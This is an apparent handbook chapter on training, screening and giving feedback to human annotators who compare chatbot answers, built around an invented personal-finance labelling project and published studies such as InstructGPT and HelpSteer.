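> A user has $5,000 in a one-year savings deposit that pays 4%, with seven months to go. Taking the money out early costs three months' interest. The user also owes $5,000 on a credit card at 20%, can pay back very little of it until the deposit ends, and keeps another $2,000 for emergencies. Should the user take the money out of the deposit now? Answer A is "No. You would pay a penalty and lose guaranteed interest. If you're unsure, consult an adviser." Answer B is "Yes. Taking the money out costs about $167, made up of a $50 penalty and $117 in interest you won't earn. Keeping the card debt for seven more months would cost about $580. Ask the bank to confirm the penalty, then use the deposit to clear the card. Keep your $2,000 for emergencies." The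 user can clear the debt now or wait seven months, so you need to know what each choice costs. You check the figures before comparing anything else. The penalty is 5,000 × 0.04 × 3/12 = $50, and the lost interest is 5,000 × 0.04 × 7/12, or about $117. Card interest is 5,000 × 0.20 × 7/12, or about $583 if the debt doesn't shrink, so $580 is a fair estimate. The deposit has earned about $83 so far, so it still covers the debt after the penalty. You then apply rule 3. Clearing the debt now saves more than $400, which a user who followed answer A would lose, and answer B contains no serious error. You therefore choose B and record rule 3. You don't need rule 4, because the user isn't in a dispute, and rules 5 and 6 matter only when rules 3 and 4 don't decide. Suppose instead that the card charges no interest for the next nine months, with the same two answers. Taking the money out still costs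 $167 but no longer saves anything, because the user can clear the card when the deposit ends. Answer B is now wrong, so you choose A and record rule 3.

The changed version is a near miss, a case that looks almost the same but gets the opposite label. From the first version alone, annotators could wrongly conclude that the longer answer wins, that the answer with figures wins, or that an answer with "consult an adviser" loses. The changed version rules out these lessons because its winner is short, has no figures and ends with that phrase. Only the interest on the card differs between the two versions, so annotators have to connect the label to what the advice would cost the user.

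The reasons matter as much as the near miss. Without the reasons, annotators would know that the interest changed the result but not which calculation to do for the next question. The steps also have annotators do the calculation before they judge style, because someone who has already decided that B sounds thorough may check it less strictly.

The lead should time the steps. According to *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery*, when trainers show annotators how to outline complex shapes but don't give them enough time to do it, annotators may add superficial detail to make their work look right. In the finance project, they might record "rule 3" without calculating anything. Rule 8 allows five minutes for checks, so a walk-through that takes an experienced person ten would set the wrong expectation.

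The lead also needs more than one walk-through. Accuracy decides the result in both versions above, so the lead should add others where the result depends on a tax dispute, a clearer next step or a tie, and one where the annotator should skip the item.

### How to keep an example from becoming a template

Adding more examples doesn't help if they resemble each other. In five of the 14 datasets Parmar and colleagues studied, the pattern was more common in the collected data than in the examples, and those five had between 7 and 18 examples each. The examples have to differ in the features writers might copy, including their opening, length and use of lists. If the finance project also asked annotators to write answers, the lead could show one that opens with a recommendation, one that starts with a calculation, and one that first asks which country the user lives in.

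Parmar and colleagues also suggest keeping a growing pool of good examples from the data already collected and showing each annotator a different random selection. Suppose that showing every annotator the same opening raises its share of answers by 30 percentage points, as it did for "how long". If the pool instead contains ten different openings and annotators see each equally often, they copy as much as before, but each opening gains only about 3 points.

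Other annotators' work can make good training material. In a second experiment by Doroudi and colleagues, people who checked other workers' solutions and people who read expert solutions both got 59% correct. The researchers had picked one short and one long solution for each person to check. A subgroup of 34 people who had checked only medium and long solutions got 69% correct, but the researchers chose this subgroup after collecting the data. Even if the result holds, a project that trains a chatbot should not select examples by length, because its annotators would come to think that long answers are better.

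A pool can also spread mistakes. In the test on rewritten sentences, the researchers sometimes gave writers another worker's version to rewrite instead of the original. Variety in wording rose from 68 to 74 on the scale, but the share of rewrites with the correct meaning fell from 74% to 68%. Someone who knows the rules should therefore check each answer before it enters the pool. For comparisons, the lead should make sure every random selection covers the same rules, or annotators will learn different standards.

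There is less evidence for contrasting pairs, such as the two versions of the savings question. In the test on rewritten sentences, two of the 20 original sentences accounted for 22% of the incorrect results. One was a question about which of two courses was easier, which people rewrote as a question about whether one was easier than the other. The researchers think showing such mistakes as negative examples may help, but they didn't test this. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, practice on pairs did no better than practice on single passages. Each pair put a person's text beside a model's without isolating one deciding fact, so the experiment is a poor test of near misses. The case for near misses rests mostly on the argument that they rule out wrong explanations.

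The lead can check during collection whether annotators are copying the examples. Before anyone sees an example, a few annotators write answers, which shows how common each opening or format already is. The lead then splits the 40 annotators into two groups of 20, gives the groups different examples, and counts the same openings and formats after everyone has written five answers. If about 30% of answers open with a recommendation, the difference between two groups of 100 answers has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 × 2/100), or about 6.5 percentage points. A difference of more than 13 points, or two standard errors, would be hard to explain by chance. The real threshold is somewhat higher because answers by the same person tend to resemble each other.

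If the count reveals copying, the lead should replace the examples. Asking annotators for more variety probably won't be enough, since OpenAI's safety annotators had to guess what "diverse" meant and guessed wrong. For comparisons, before the work starts, the lead can count how often the walk-throughs prefer the longer answer, the answer with figures or the answer with a referral. The lead can do the same for the test questions, because annotators would learn the same wrong lesson from a skewed set.

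## Trial tasks and test questions before the real work

Annotators who have read the rules and walk-throughs may still apply them differently from the project lead, and this only shows once they label something. A trial lets them make their first mistakes on items that won't be used to train the model. The lead then has to work out whether a wrong answer came from the annotator or the guideline.

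### What each stage catches

The first stage is a comprehension check, in which annotators answer a few questions about the guidelines before they label anything. It can reveal who skimmed the guidelines, but only if the questions require annotators to apply them. In the invented finance project, annotators who took "responsible" to mean "cautious" could still have answered "Which answer should you prefer?" with "the more responsible one". A better question describes a case, such as "Two answers about a savings account are equally good, but one adds 'consult an adviser'. What do you mark?"

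Annotators next work through practice items with explained answers, which reveal rules they can repeat but not apply. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024) had freelancers compare chatbot replies to worries about vaccines. Each freelancer first judged nine practice items and, after each one, saw the correct choice, the reasons for it and the relevant passages highlighted.

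A scored trial without any help then shows who can reach the right answer alone. Stureborg and colleagues used three easy questions and removed anyone who got one wrong. A test this short can miss a misread rule. An annotator who misreads a rule that decides one item in five, but is otherwise perfect, has a 51% chance of passing (0.8³).

For the main work, the researchers invited back only the 8% who scored best on the practice items. Agreement between annotators rose from 57.3% to 73.2%. Selection probably helped, but the researchers also raised the pay, offered bonuses, sent individual feedback and used replies from stronger models, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

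After the trial, the annotators and the lead discuss the items they labeled differently. This discussion is the core of calibration, in which they label the same items and talk until they apply the rules the same way. Talking usually reveals whether someone overlooked a figure or read a rule in a way its writer hadn't foreseen, which a score can't show. OpenAI's researchers held such discussions in 2020 before drafting their summarization guidelines.

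The last stage is to revise the guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues amended InstructGPT's instructions when they were confusing or inconsistent. Revision often continues into the paid work. Lambert describes a typical six-week contract with a data vendor. The first weeks are for further calibration, and the developer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones.

### Screening by agreement with researchers

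InstructGPT's annotators had to handle requests that could be toxic, sexual, violent or political, so OpenAI screened candidates for more than general care. Ouyang and colleagues used four criteria:

- how often the candidate agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive
- how often the candidate ranked answers as the researchers did
- how well the candidate answered sensitive requests, on a scale from 1 to 7
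- for which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to recognise sensitive speech

The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the first two and an average score of 6 on the third, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgement. That was sensible, because short tests are noisy. On a 20-item test, someone whose long-run agreement is exactly 75% will score below 75% about 38% of the time.

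OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, but didn't screen them or use their labels for training. These held-out annotators agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (± 1.3), compared with 72.6% (± 1.5) for the screened group. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The fourth criterion may have produced a more varied group, or the unscreened annotators may have relied more on a simple feature everyone could see. Either way, the screening selected for agreement with the researchers, which doesn't guarantee agreement among the annotators.

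DeepMind set a higher bar for GopherCite, a model that backs up its answers with quotations. According to *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), annotators whose preferences matched the researchers' on 85% of a test set joined a pool of "super raters", who produced all the training data. The pool grew during the project. This approach lets a project start with a few trusted people and add others as they qualify. But if a project's researchers agree with each other only 73% of the time, as OpenAI's did on summaries, an 85% bar would exclude most of them too. In that case, the test set needs items on which the researchers have already resolved their disagreements.

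### NVIDIA's HelpSteer projects

NVIDIA has published several collections of annotators' judgements and described in unusual detail how it obtained them. The first, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), used about 200 annotators in the United States, engaged through Scale AI. Candidates did preliminary assignments, including a check of their English, then took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers.

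*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept most of this procedure but used about 1,000 annotators. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The table gives their agreement as weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large differences far more than small ones.

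| Quality | At first | After improvements | After a final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Wordiness | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Some of the improvement may have come from clearer guidelines. The researchers and Scale settled how to treat unclear cases, such as whether a coherent answer has to fit the earlier conversation, and how to rate helpfulness when the user's request is unclear. But over the same period they removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and where five people had rated an answer, they kept only the three ratings closest together. Both steps raise agreement even if the guidelines don't change. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will always make the same choice, and keeping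 those three gives perfect agreement. An average of 3.41 annotators per sample suggests that about a fifth of the samples had five, and those were the samples with the worst disagreements.

The final filter dropped samples whose remaining ratings still differed by more than 2 points. In all, the researchers and the vendor discarded about half of the annotations. The annotations they kept may well be good training data, but 0.791 doesn't measure how well 1,000 people understood their instructions. The first column comes closer, so it's the one to compare with a trial.

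In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) switched from ratings to comparisons, with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge languages other than English. They all wrote a short reason for each choice. They could search the web but not use language models. They also had to skip requests for financial advice, so the finance project couldn't use the guidelines unchanged.

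After similar filtering, kappa was 0.896 for general questions, 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for other languages. The specialists faced stricter entry requirements, but their agreement was no higher than on general questions, possibly because their items were harder.

The lower figure for other languages probably doesn't reflect worse understanding. Kappa measures disagreement against the spread of the ratings, so it falls when people avoid the ends of the scale. These annotators worked for a different vendor, Translated, and more often rated one answer only slightly better than the other. A rough calculation from the published spread suggests that they differed from one another about as much as annotators did on general questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements, though the multilingual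 prompts may also have been easier. A trial should therefore compare how strongly people prefer an answer as well as which one they choose.

### How test questions can mislead

Annotators who get feedback on test questions learn from the whole set, including how often each label is correct. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) measured how this affects their later work. The researchers asked freelancers to judge search results from an online shop. For example, an iPhone matches a search for "iphone", but an iPhone case doesn't. Other results could be off topic or spam.

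The researchers randomly assigned 255 workers to five versions of the job, which differed only in the training questions. Workers answered 20 training questions before they started and five more for every 20 real items, and they received an explanation after each mistake. In the real items, 82.67% of results were "Not Matching".

| "Not Matching" among the training questions | Workers who passed training | Average accuracy on the real items |
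|---|---|---|
| 8% | 19 | 69.0% |
| 23.3% | 18 | 70.8% |
| 47.3% | 25 | 74.9% |
| 56% | 37 | 76.3% |
| 84% | 17 | 79.0% |

Individual workers did best when the training questions resembled the real items. But someone who answered "Not Matching" every time would have scored 82.67%, so part of that success may only come from a habit of giving the most common answer.

The majority vote of five workers supports this suspicion. It was most accurate, at 87.67%, in the group whose training questions had nearly equal shares of "Matching" and "Not Matching". In the group trained on 84% "Not Matching", it was 85% accurate. Voting added almost 13 percentage points to individual accuracy in the first group but only 6 in the second, as one would expect if the lopsided training had taught people to err in the same direction. However, the evidence is thin. The published percentages fit a test set of 600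 results, which would mean the two votes differed by only 16 results, and the share of off-topic questions also varied between the groups.

Order can have a similar effect. Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, gave workers 30 documents each and asked which were relevant to a topic. When only three were relevant and these came last, workers missed relevant documents and marked many irrelevant ones as relevant. With 15 relevant and 15 irrelevant documents, order made no significant difference. This evidence is limited to a single topic and 20 workers per arrangement, but mixing the labels from the start takes no extra work.

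Another fault is that some test questions catch workers who aren't reading but miss those who have misunderstood the task. In 5% of their items, for example, Stureborg and colleagues told workers which option to select. The most serious fault is a wrong answer key, because annotators who follow the guidelines correctly lose points, and those who stay learn the mistake as if it were a rule.

### Agreement with the researchers, and their blind spots

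An answer key can be wrong because everyone who wrote it overlooked the same thing. A project that keeps only the annotators who agree with its researchers keeps the people most likely to share their blind spots and dismisses some who might have pointed them out. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) warns that high agreement achieved by removing dissenting annotators is manufactured consensus, which developers mistake for quality. Selecting annotators this way is common. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found that consistency with experts was among the main reasons researchers in its field gave for selecting annotators.

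GopherCite shows that strict screening of annotators does not fix a gap in the researchers' own criterion. Its annotators judged whether a quotation supported the answer, and on one set of questions the model's best answers were plausible and supported 80% of the time. On a test built around common misconceptions, its answers were rarely true even when a quotation supported them. A quoted document may be wrong or describe a fictional world. A super rater who agreed with the researchers every time would still have approved these false answers, because the criterion did not cover whether an answer was true.

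*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) illustrates how far researchers' judgments can differ from those of other qualified people. In one collection of comparisons, the researchers who created a chatbot test judged the same answers as the experts they had recruited. Of the 246 cases in which each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels in 30.5% and named opposite winners in 8.5%. Both sets of labels still ranked the six models in the same order, so a developer who checked only the ranking would miss the disagreement, even though a reward model learns from the individual labels.

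The usual reply is that agreement with the researchers is the goal of prescriptive guidelines. Someone who thinks an interest-free loan costs the same as one with interest is making a mistake, not offering a neglected perspective. Screening doesn't create the researchers' blind spots either, since the same flawed guidelines would mislead unscreened annotators.

This reply is convincing for calculations, checkable facts and settled policy, but it fails where the researchers have no special authority, as with tone, offence or the needs of users in other countries. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) makes a similar distinction, matching small, trained groups with prescriptive guidelines and larger groups with descriptive ones. Where researchers lack special authority, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends recruiting annotators who reflect the target population, with quotas if necessary.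 *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 people in five countries were asked for their own preferences. They still had a training phase in which they could ask questions, so a project can teach people the task without selecting them for their opinions.

InstructGPT is a mixed case, because its annotators applied written criteria and also used their own taste. Annotators who hadn't been screened preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 about as often as those who had. This is some evidence that screening hadn't selected people with peculiar tastes, but the two models differed so much in quality that even people with quite different tastes would probably have agreed.

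A project can screen annotators and still reduce the risk of bias by having a separate team do the screening. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate team recruited and checked the 46 annotators, and it could exclude people only for reasons unrelated to what the study measured. It excluded one person, whose inclusion would have changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. This kept the researchers from choosing annotators who favoured their result, but it didn't protect against gaps in the guidelines, which the researchers had written themselves. To find such gaps, somebody has to ask the people who fail a trial why they answered as they did, before dismissing them.

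### A trial for the finance project

After the comprehension check and some practice, the lead of the invented project could give all 40 annotators the same 48 pairs. At six minutes a pair, this would take each annotator nearly five hours, which the developer should pay for.

| Category | Pairs | Rule tested |
|---|---|---|
| One answer contains a serious error | 12 | 3 |
| Tax dispute, lawsuit or bankruptcy | 8 | 4 |
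| One answer makes the next step clearer | 8 | 5 |
| One answer adds a needless referral | 8 | 6 |
| Equally good answers | 6 | 7 |
| Items to skip | 6 | 8 and 9 |

Answer A wins 18 of the 36 pairs that have a winner, and the longer answer also wins 18 of the 36. A referral helps an answer in eight pairs and counts against it in eight others. The lead shuffles the categories and tells annotators that real work will contain far fewer disputes. A financial adviser who didn't help write the rules also labels all 48 pairs without seeing the lead's key. If the adviser and the lead still disagree about a pair after discussing it, the lead replaces that pair.

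Two results send the guideline back for rewriting:

- On any one pair, 14 or more of the 40 annotators choose the same wrong answer. If careful annotators err independently on 15% of items, the chance of this happening anywhere in the trial is below 7%.
- Four or more annotators each get at least six of the eight pairs under one rule wrong, in the same direction. A careful annotator would do this by chance about once in 4,000 trials, so four of them have almost certainly found another way to read the rule.

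An annotator needs retraining if they are the only one who misapplies a rule in this way, or if they get more than a quarter of the pairs wrong after the lead excludes those with a faulty rule. About one careful annotator in 40 will exceed that error rate through bad luck, so the lead offers more practice and a fresh set of pairs before dismissing anyone.

Suppose that in one pair, a debt collector has threatened in writing to sue a user. The lead's key applies rule 4 and prefers the answer that recommends a lawyer, but 21 annotators choose the other answer and record rule 5. They explain that a threat isn't a lawsuit, which is a fair reading of the rule. The lead changes "a lawsuit" to "a lawsuit or a written threat of one", then tests the new wording on eight new pairs, since everyone has heard the answers to the old ones. Another annotator got 15 pairs wrong, including nine of the 12 with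 a serious error. Colleagues did well on those 12, so that annotator needs practice at calculating interest, and rule 3 can stay as it is.

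## Feedback during the work, and the cost of delay

Somebody has to keep reading the labels after the trial and telling annotators what they got wrong, because a trial can't catch every problem. In the invented finance project, annotators might not see a question about a dead parent's debts until the third week, and people who applied a rule correctly in the trial may slowly start to apply it differently. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who labelled the sentiment of tweets. Their typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 by the sixth batch, and they gave the same label in longer and longer runs. They spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others, so a project lead couldn't have used speed to choose which labels to check.

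### What a useful correction contains

Workers on websites for small paid tasks used to get very little feedback. According to *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2012), they were told only whether their work was accepted or rejected, often days later.

Suppose a user in the finance project asks whether to put a $2,000 bonus towards a student loan or a pension. Both answers give the same advice, but B also recommends a lawyer who handles debt and lists the papers to bring. An annotator chooses B. Under rule 6, which applies when the answers are otherwise equal and the user isn't in a dispute, A is slightly better. If the annotator learns only that the label was wrong, they have to guess why, and might decide that answers should recommend paying off loans first or that shorter answers are better. Length is the easiest difference to see, so many annotators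 could guess that length was the reason, and a correction meant to remove one shared error would create another. An overall score such as 82% helps even less because it doesn't identify the item.

Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020), in *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, collected advice from more than 30 experienced project managers at the financial data company Bloomberg. They recommend written feedback that includes a copy of the item, an explanation of the error, and the rule or example that applies. If no rule covers the case, the lead should consider changing the guidelines, because a new rule that appears only in one person's feedback will reach nobody else. This is practical advice and not the result of an experiment. A chance to reply, which OpenAI's annotators had when they summarised books, is a sensible addition. The lead of the finance project could write:

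> You chose B for item 412. Both answers give the same advice, but B adds a referral. Rule 4 calls for a referral only in a tax dispute, a lawsuit or a bankruptcy, and I don't see one here. Under rule 6, the label should be "A slightly better". If I've missed something, you can reply here and I'll answer by tomorrow.

The annotator might reply that the user's last line mentions a court date over the loan. Then rule 4 does apply, B was the right choice, and the lead made the mistake. Without a way to reply, the annotator would have learned to ignore lawsuits.

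### Experts, other workers and self-assessment

*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of running a writing task by randomly assigning freelancers on Mechanical Turk to four groups. The freelancers read short passages and wrote two multiple-choice questions about each. The researchers wanted questions that people could answer but language models couldn't.

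One group only wrote questions. A second also explained what made each question hard. The other two groups took a tutorial and then wrote questions in three small rounds, with feedback after each. The feedback compared the writer's difficulty and creativity scores with the average, quoted any ambiguous questions, and listed the writer's best and worst ones. Only the top 80% of writers went on to the next round.

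These last two groups differed in who did the grading. In one, three experts graded at least four of each writer's questions in every round, which took about 30 minutes of expert time per writer. In the other, experts graded only the first round, then promoted the best fifth of the writers to grade everyone else's questions in the later rounds.

The researchers measured difficulty by subtracting a model's accuracy from people's accuracy. The table gives this gap, in percentage points, for the questions on which everyone who checked them agreed.

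| Method | Gap with RoBERTa | Gap with UnifiedQA | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 7.0 | 2.9 | $1.75 |
| Writing and explaining | 5.5 | 2.9 | $2.00 |
| Training, with other workers' judgements | 9.7 | 1.4 | $5.00 |
| Training, with experts' judgements | 13.9 | 6.7 | $3.76 |

Expert judgements led to the hardest questions for both models. They also cost less than other workers' judgements, although counting the researchers' own time raises the price to $4.23. Other workers agreed with each other less than experts did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33, compared with 0.65), so a writer's feedback depended heavily on who graded the work. In the group graded mostly by other workers, question difficulty rose most after the first round, the only one that experts had graded. Asking for explanations didn't help either, and about half of them were copies or near-copies of others,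 such as a remark that the question required good knowledge.

The experiment is weaker evidence for feedback itself. Only a fifth of the people who finished the tutorial reached the final round, and no group went through the same selection without feedback, so the experts may have mostly found good writers instead of training them. The advantage also depends on the measure. Across all the questions that ten people had checked, including those they disagreed about, UnifiedQA's gap was no larger with expert judgements (3.0) than with writing only (3.3). Models trained on the experts' set also didn't do substantially better than models trained on the others. Both models are long obsolete, but that doesn't much affect the comparison between experts and other workers.

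Dow and colleagues had tested feedback more directly. They paid freelancers to review six products they owned. One group got no assessment. Workers in the second group filled in a checklist about each review after writing it. For the third group, an expert filled in the same checklist, gave a rating and added comments while the worker was writing the next review. The expert rated the original version of every review from 1 to 9, without knowing which group it came from.

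| Assessment | Average rating | Reviews the writers revised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.69 | Not offered |
| Self-assessment | 6.35 | 24.8% |
| Expert feedback | 6.01 | 56.5% |

Both kinds of assessment were significantly better than none, and the difference between them wasn't significant. With self-assessment, ratings also rose by about a quarter of a point from one review to the next. However, the analysis covers only 105 of the 207 people who took part, and only 20 of the 67 in the self-assessment group. Dow and colleagues left out 25 people who had quit early, all from the two groups with assessment. They acknowledge that those who remained may simply have been more diligent.

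If the result holds, much of the benefit came from the checklist, which takes almost no effort to show. The finance project already does something similar by requiring annotators to record the rule they based each choice on. But a checklist can't correct an annotator's misreading of a rule, and people in the experiment rated their own reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did.

Test questions with immediate feedback also give workers an outside judgement quickly. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) asked freelancers to draw boxes around every face in a photograph. They tried five standard ways to improve the work, including bonuses and splitting the task into smaller parts. Only the test questions helped. After each one, workers saw the correct boxes next to their own, and their average accuracy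 was 75.5 out of 100, compared with 73.7 for workers without feedback.

Feedback may also spread habits that nobody asked for. In the experiment by Nangia and colleagues, 15% of the questions written with expert feedback were generic, such as "Which of the following is true?", compared with 3% in the group that only wrote questions. The answer options were also longer, averaging 9.1 words instead of 3.7. The product reviews averaged 672 characters after expert feedback and 541 without any feedback. The longer reviews may well be better, but if annotators write model answers for a chatbot and most of the comments they receive point out something missing, their answers will probably get longer too.

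### The evidence on delay

These experiments compared feedback with no feedback, or one source of feedback with another. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that varied only how soon annotators comparing chatbot answers received corrections.

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest case from a real project. For about a year, two groups of annotators created conversations with a chatbot that answers from documents. Seven IBM employees could message the researchers and get an immediate reply. Forty people at an outside company received answers in batches, through an intermediary who met the researchers weekly. In the final review, 87% of the employees' conversations passed, compared with 69% of the outside group's. Delay is only one possible reason for the difference. The employees were paid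 by the hour, while the outside group was paid only for accepted conversations. The employees were also generally more experienced, and they did the reviewing.

Psychologists can control the timing of feedback better, but their tasks are much simpler. In *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025), students sorted 600 rectangles filled with dots into two groups. Some heard a tone after each answer that told them whether it was right. Others heard six tones after every six answers. When only the size of the rectangle mattered, late feedback slowed learning at first but made no difference by the end (84% correct, compared with 85%). When students had to combine size and density in a way that is hard to put into words, those with late feedback finished at 71% and those with immediate feedback at 82%.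 Judging which answer is better overall is probably more like the second task.

The delay in this experiment lasted seconds, though, and it wasn't the only difference. The late tones were sorted, with those for correct answers first, so students couldn't tell which of the six rectangles they had got wrong. The loss may therefore be partly due to the lack of that information, which is the first thing Tseng and colleagues would include in a correction.

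Studies of teaching differ on when feedback works best. The review *Optimal timing of treatment for errors in second language learning* found that immediate feedback worked at least as well as delayed feedback. In *The Impact of Prompts and Feedback*, which tested students over several sessions, the group with prompts and delayed feedback did best. The delay may have helped by giving students time to think about a difficult task. So a correction the next morning may teach annotators as much as one given within seconds.

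Late feedback to a student harms at most the student, but annotators keep producing training data while they wait, and any mistakes they are making go into it. This harm doesn't depend on how people learn, and the lead can calculate it.

### How wrong labels build up

Suppose that the 40 annotators of the finance project each make 60 comparisons a day for 30 working days, or 72,000 in total. One comparison in ten depends on a rule that all of them misread, and the misreading always leads to the wrong choice. Uncorrected, it produces 240 wrong labels a day, or 7,200 over the whole project. Once the lead corrects the misreading, everyone applies the rule properly, but the earlier labels stay as they are.

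| Days until correction | Wrong labels | Share of the 7,200 affected | Share of the whole dataset | Score difference the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 480 | 6.7% | 0.7% | 2.64 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 33.3% | 3.3% | 0.69 |
| 15 | 3,600 | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| 20 | 4,800 | 66.7% | 6.7% | −0.69 |

After a ten-day delay, only 3.3% of the whole dataset is wrong because of the misreading. If annotators also mislabel 15% of all other comparisons, someone who checks 100 random labels at the end will find about three errors from the misreading and 13 or 14 ordinary ones. A lead who expects some noise would probably accept the dataset.

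The reward model, however, has to learn this rule from the comparisons that depend on it, and a third of those are wrong. The last column uses the formula for paired comparisons. With 4,800 right labels and 2,400 wrong ones, the right kind of answer leads by ln(4,800 / 2,400), or 0.69. A correction after two days would have left it with a lead of 2.64. If the correction comes after 15 days, the right and wrong labels cancel out and the reward model learns nothing about the rule, although 95% of the dataset is unaffected. If it comes later still, the model learns the opposite of the rule. A real reward model could also learn something from similar comparisons, and a real misreading would sometimes give the right answer by accident, so the damage would usually be less clear-cut.

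The correction also has to reach everyone. Suppose the lead explains the rule on day 10 in a video call that half the annotators miss, and nobody writes it down. The absent half will produce another 120 wrong labels a day for 20 days, or 2,400. That brings the total to 4,800, the same as if nobody had heard the correction until day 20.

Giving 40 annotators detailed individual feedback every two days is hardly realistic, since one round would take 20 hours at the 30 minutes per person that Nangia and colleagues needed. But when everyone misreads the same rule, the mistake can be found in anyone's work. If the rule affects 10% of comparisons and the lead reads 30 random ones at the end of the first day, the chance that at least one depends on the rule is about 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). One wrong label could be a slip, so the lead has to ask the annotator for the reason. If the annotator misread the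 rule, the lead can send one explanation to all 40 people and keep individual feedback for individual mistakes.

### Weekly batches and a changing model

A ten-day delay can happen even when everyone works promptly. The typical contract that Lambert describes runs for six weeks, and the data vendor delivers in weekly batches. Six weeks are 30 working days, so the finance project would receive 12,000 comparisons a week. The first batch arrives at the end of day 5. If the lead spends the second week checking it and agreeing on a correction with the vendor, annotators start to apply the correction on day 11. By then they have made 2,400 wrong choices.

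Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that developers throw out much of the early batches because they serve as calibration. If the finance project discarded its first two batches, it would remove all 2,400 wrong labels but also lose 21,600 others. At the price in Lambert's example, those two batches would cost about $167,000. A correction on day 3 is therefore worth a lot, even if it means reading labels before the first delivery.

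The schedule leaves little time to fix problems. Developers hope the new data will improve their model by the fourth or fifth week, and they need a working training process from the start to find out whether it does. Without one, they can't tell the vendor what to change until most of the data has arrived. They can't easily pause either, because vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead. Lambert describes teams that in the last weeks have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models they don't trust.

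Preference data also loses value as the model changes. Annotators compare answers from one version of the model, and the reward model is trained on those comparisons. Training then changes the language model's answers, and the new ones may be unlike any the reward model has seen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as a common source of error and suggests collecting data in repeated rounds. Meta, for example, collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Lambert considers data from the current model or a closely related one particularly important, but notes that the evidence for this is not well documented.

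In the finance project, the first model might often leave out the interest when calculating how long a loan will last. Annotators prefer the answers that include it, and the next model nearly always includes it. Its main fault may now be answering as if every user were American. More comparisons of the first model's answers would train the reward model to spot a mistake that has become rare, but not the new one. Instruction data stays useful for longer, because a good answer written by a person doesn't depend on what the current model writes.

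A late correction can therefore leave annotators few chances to apply it. Suppose early training on labels based on the misreading has pushed "consult an adviser" into 99% of the model's answers. Only about 2% of pairs (2 × 0.99 × 0.01) would then contain one answer with the phrase and one without. The annotators now know to mark down a needless referral, but in nearly every pair both answers have one. To give them more useful pairs, the developer would have to add answers from an older model or write some without the phrase.

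Training more often keeps the comparisons up to date but leaves less time to check them. In OpenAI's 2019 project, the researchers often discovered bad labels only after training had finished. Weekly batches are a reasonable compromise if somebody checks each batch before the developer trains on it.

### Changing a rule in mid-project

Some corrections require a change to the guidelines, and Tseng and colleagues distinguish two kinds. An update explains an existing rule or adds an example, so earlier labels remain valid. A modification changes what a rule requires, so the project has to review, repair or discard some earlier labels. Everyone responsible for the project should approve a modification first.

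This distinction is useful but easy to get wrong, because the lead judges a change by the rule's intended meaning. The lead of the finance project would see adding the missing condition on referrals to "Prefer the more responsible answer" as an update. But for annotators who had read "responsible" as "cautious", it reverses the correct label on thousands of comparisons. The lead can test a change by having a few annotators relabel some old items under the new wording. If their choices change, the old labels need review.

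A change log records what changed, when, and what it means for earlier labels. The one for the finance project might look like this:

| Version | In force from | Change | Earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Day 1 | First version | None |
| 1.1 | Day 4 | New example for rule 6; no choices changed in a test on 20 old items | Still valid |
| 2.0 | Day 11 | Rule 4 now also covers divorce and a dead parent's debts | Check all items on these two subjects |

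The annotation software should also save the guidelines' version number with every label. A date is less reliable, because an annotator may be working from a saved copy or from a page opened before the change. Tseng and colleagues advise against local copies for this reason, and recommend that one person own the guidelines and that the document show its version number and effective date. Recording which model wrote the answers also helps the developer tell a change in the annotators from a change in the model.

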